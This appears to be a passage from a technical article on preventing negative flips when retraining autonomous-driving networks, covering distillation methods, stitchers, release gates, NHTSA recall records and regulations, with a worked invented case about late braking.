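Yan and colleagues proposed a more selective repair in 2020, called focal distillation. It adds a term to the loss that penalises the new network for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right:

sum over examples of [α + β × (1 if the old network was right, otherwise 0)] × d(new output, old output)

Here d measures the distance between the two outputs. With α = 1 and β = 5, an example the old network got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. Yan and colleagues also found that using an ensemble (a group of networks whose outputs are combined) as the reference reduced negative flips further without affecting accuracy. *ELODI* (2022) trains a single network to imitate an ensemble, so only one network has to run after release.

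*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on ImageNet. The old network knew half of the classes, and the new one had to learn all of them. The paper's method, MPT, distils from both the old network and a separately trained new one. During training it also adds a constant to the logits of the new classes. This makes the network more likely to predict a new class, so it has to learn wider margins for the old ones. The last column can be calculated from the other error rates, because half of the test images belong to new classes.

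| Method | Negative flip rate | Error, old classes | Error, all classes | Error, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% | 37.4% |
| Focal distillation | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% | 37.7% |
| ELODI | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% | 37.0% |
| MPT, matching probabilities | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% | 40.8% |
| MPT, matching logits | 6.02% | 25.46% | 34.12% | 42.8% |

MPT prevents about a third of the negative flips but moves part of the error to the new classes. ELODI prevents fewer flips but lowers the error on both the old and new classes. In this comparison, ELODI needed eight new networks as teachers, while MPT needed one. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which closer agreement with the old model tends to reduce the improvement an update brings.

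These experiments added classes and kept the training settings fixed, so they do not show how well distillation would undo a change of learning rate. In the invented case, most recordings show the stationary car with its brake lights on, and networks from both recipes brake in much the same way on them. Distilling on those frames would do little to stop the new networks relying on the lights. The team would have to distil on frames where the two recipes disagree, but these mostly show cars with their brake lights off, which the team's recordings lack.

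### Averaging and ensembles

Averaging the weights of two networks adds no computation at run time, but Kwok and colleagues point out that it requires networks with no loss barrier between them. Networks trained from scratch usually end up in separate valleys, so the average of an old and a new network in the invented case would probably drive badly. Averaging is more promising if the team fine-tunes the old network with the new settings, because fine-tuned copies often stay in the same valley. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) cites work from 2023 that reduced regressions by moving a new model's weights part of the way back towards those of the old model.

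An ensemble avoids the barrier by combining outputs, but five planners need about five times the computing power of one. The team should average the networks' scores for a shared set of candidate trajectories rather than the trajectories themselves. If one network plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average path runs into it. An ensemble reduces only the differences between seeds, so it would not help in the invented case, where all five new networks brake late for the same reason.

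### Retraining only part of the network

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that retraining only the last layer of an image classifier, on data where a spurious feature no longer predicts the answer, can be enough to make the classifier robust to that feature. This works if the frozen layers already contain the feature the network should use. A successful repair would therefore show that the new planners represent the distance to a stationary car but give it too little weight.

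Freezing most of a network does not prevent new mistakes. Ricci and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer when they added classes, and the negative flip rate was still 7.08%. MPT reduced it to 3.26%.

In a system with separate perception and planning networks, the problem can lie in the connection between them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, replaced the perception network of a CARLA planner and left its driving policy unchanged. The policy had learned to read the old network's internal vectors, so a new set of initial weights was enough to lower the driving score from 98.58 to 34.91. The team then compared retraining or fine-tuning the policy with adding a stitcher, a small layer that translates the new vectors into the old format. A linear stitcher computes

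old-format vector ≈ A × (new vector) + b

Suppose the old vector was (a, b₂), and the new network swaps the two values and doubles one, giving (2b₂, a). Multiplying the new vector by a matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) restores the original exactly. Li and colleagues fitted the linear stitcher by least squares on 2,048 pairs of vectors. A convolutional stitcher, trained with labelled scenes, could correct larger changes. The table gives the driving scores.

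| Change to the perception network | No repair | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New initial weights | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real recordings instead of simulated ones | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

For the change of sensors, retraining took 22.18 hours and the convolutional stitcher took 0.91. The last row is surprising, since a fully retrained policy should adapt at least as well as a small layer. This may be because the stitcher learned from labelled simulator scenes, while the retrained policy used features from a network that had not been trained on simulator data. All the scores come from one type of scenario, a right turn into dense traffic, and Li and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary across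 random seeds.

The first row matters most for diagnosis. A team that retrains only its perception network with a new learning rate may see driving performance collapse and blame the learning rate, even though any retraining would have caused the collapse. If a linear stitcher restores the old behaviour, the new network still contains the information the policy needs.

Suppressing a feature requires no retraining, but when Motzkus and Bernhard did this in GTRS, the overall score rose while progress along the route fell.

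### Release gates

The hypothetical team could have avoided most of its work if its tuning process had rejected the new recipe. To do that, the process would have needed closed-loop scores for important slices as well as the average error, and several seeds for each serious candidate. Training with several seeds helps the team choose a recipe, but the car will run only one network, so that network also has to pass its own tests on routes the team did not use for selection.

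A limit on negative flips is useful in these tests. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a formulation by Xie and colleagues that restricts the negative flip rate to zero or to a fixed maximum. Zero is unrealistic for closed-loop driving. In the invented case, a new seed alone should produce a rate of about 5.7%, so a limit of zero would rule out almost every retrained network, including good ones.

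An overall limit is also too coarse. If a new network failed all five Bench2Drive routes of one scenario type that the old one had passed, the overall rate would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. *Where Did the Update Go?* reports the same problem with a model edit that looked local on average but had completely rewritten the behaviour in one subgroup. It proposes declaring before training which region of inputs an update may change, then measuring how often decisions change outside that region. Its statistical tests stay valid however often someone checks the accumulating results. For a repair to late braking, the declared region could be scenes with a stationary vehicle in the lane.

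Small slices limit what any gate can prove. If a network shows no negative flips in n independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 40 scenarios, the limit is 7.2%. The team would need 299 scenarios with no flips to show that the rate is below 1%.

Finally, a team can revert to or compare only what it has kept. For each candidate, it should store the settings, seeds, hardware type, and data, code and library versions, along with checkpoints that include the optimiser's state. It should also keep the results for each route, because it cannot count negative flips from averages.

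### Updates that changed driving in recall records

Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, document such changes publicly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, an early example is Tesla's beta 10.3, released on 23 October 2021, in which false readings of other vehicles' velocity could trigger collision warnings and automatic braking. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021) reports that Tesla attributed the problem to a communication fault between two onboard chips. An engineer who saw only the unnecessary braking might have suspected the network's training. Tesla briefly returned to version 10.2 and began distributing a corrected version on 25 October.

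A closer parallel is Waymo's school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing function keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. The updated software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The fault came from an interaction between the function and the new prediction method, since the function had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo identified the fault in October, updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

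The repair did not end the incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and queried a remote assistant about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Cars had also passed school buses before the update, but for a different reason.

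NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the repair was complete. That alone does not show that the repair failed, because almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the query, but only about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. Judging the repair would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, separated by cause.

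Other recent filings are less specific about what changed:

- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox software in use since April 2026 that could fail to respond to heavy smoke.
- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones. The affected software dates back to 2022, so no single update explains the fault.
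- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers Waymo cars and flooded roads.

Waymo finished updating its cars for the construction-zone fault in June 2026. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the company issued two more recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes.

None of the five NHTSA filings named here lists a training setting as the cause. The cause field is blank in the four from 2025 and 2026, although some describe the fault in detail elsewhere. It is unclear from the school-bus filing whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network. Public records therefore cannot show how often training settings change driving behaviour.

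### What standards and regulators require

US federal regulation has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and report any safety defects they find. So when a retrained network drives worse, NHTSA finds out mainly through incidents and recalls.

UN Regulation No. 156, which is in force in the European Union and several other markets, applies earlier. It requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates, and to assess and record whether each update affects functions that authorities have approved. The regulation covers vehicle software in general and does not set a number of seeds or a limit on negative flips. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, specifically covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release. To assess a retrained planner under either document, a team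 would need evidence of what changed, which the average validation error does not provide.

### Closing the invented case

The hypothetical team keeps its new recipe and adds training scenes with stationary cars whose brake lights are off. After it trains five networks on the enlarged dataset, success on the 40 stationary-vehicle routes rises from 60% to 84%. The old recipe reached 85%, which is less than half a route better. The repaired networks also brake in time on the stress-test scenes that the team did not use to find the slice or train the networks.

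The case now meets all three conditions. The late braking changes with the settings across seeds, the brake-light edits account for most of it, and restoring the settings or adding contradicting scenes removes it.

The added scenes could also have helped just by giving the networks more practice with stationary cars. To check, the team can add the same number of scenes with the lights on, which should help much less. It should also add the unlit scenes under the old recipe, where they are likely to make little difference.

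The repair could also teach the network to brake for unlit cars parked beside its lane, which are common on many streets. The training data should include examples of normal driving past such cars, and the team has to rerun the other 180 routes. If the success rate on those routes is unchanged, the 24-point gain on the slice raises overall success from 74.0% to about 78.4%, slightly above the old recipe's 77.6%.

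The only other remaining explanation is that the new networks trained too little. Adding scenes of unlit cars would help whether the cause was too little training or weaker SGD noise, so the team still has to compare the recipes on the original data at matched training loss. If the new networks brake late even then, the team should distrust large batches with low learning rates even in long runs, though it would also have to rule out the weaker weight decay as the cause.
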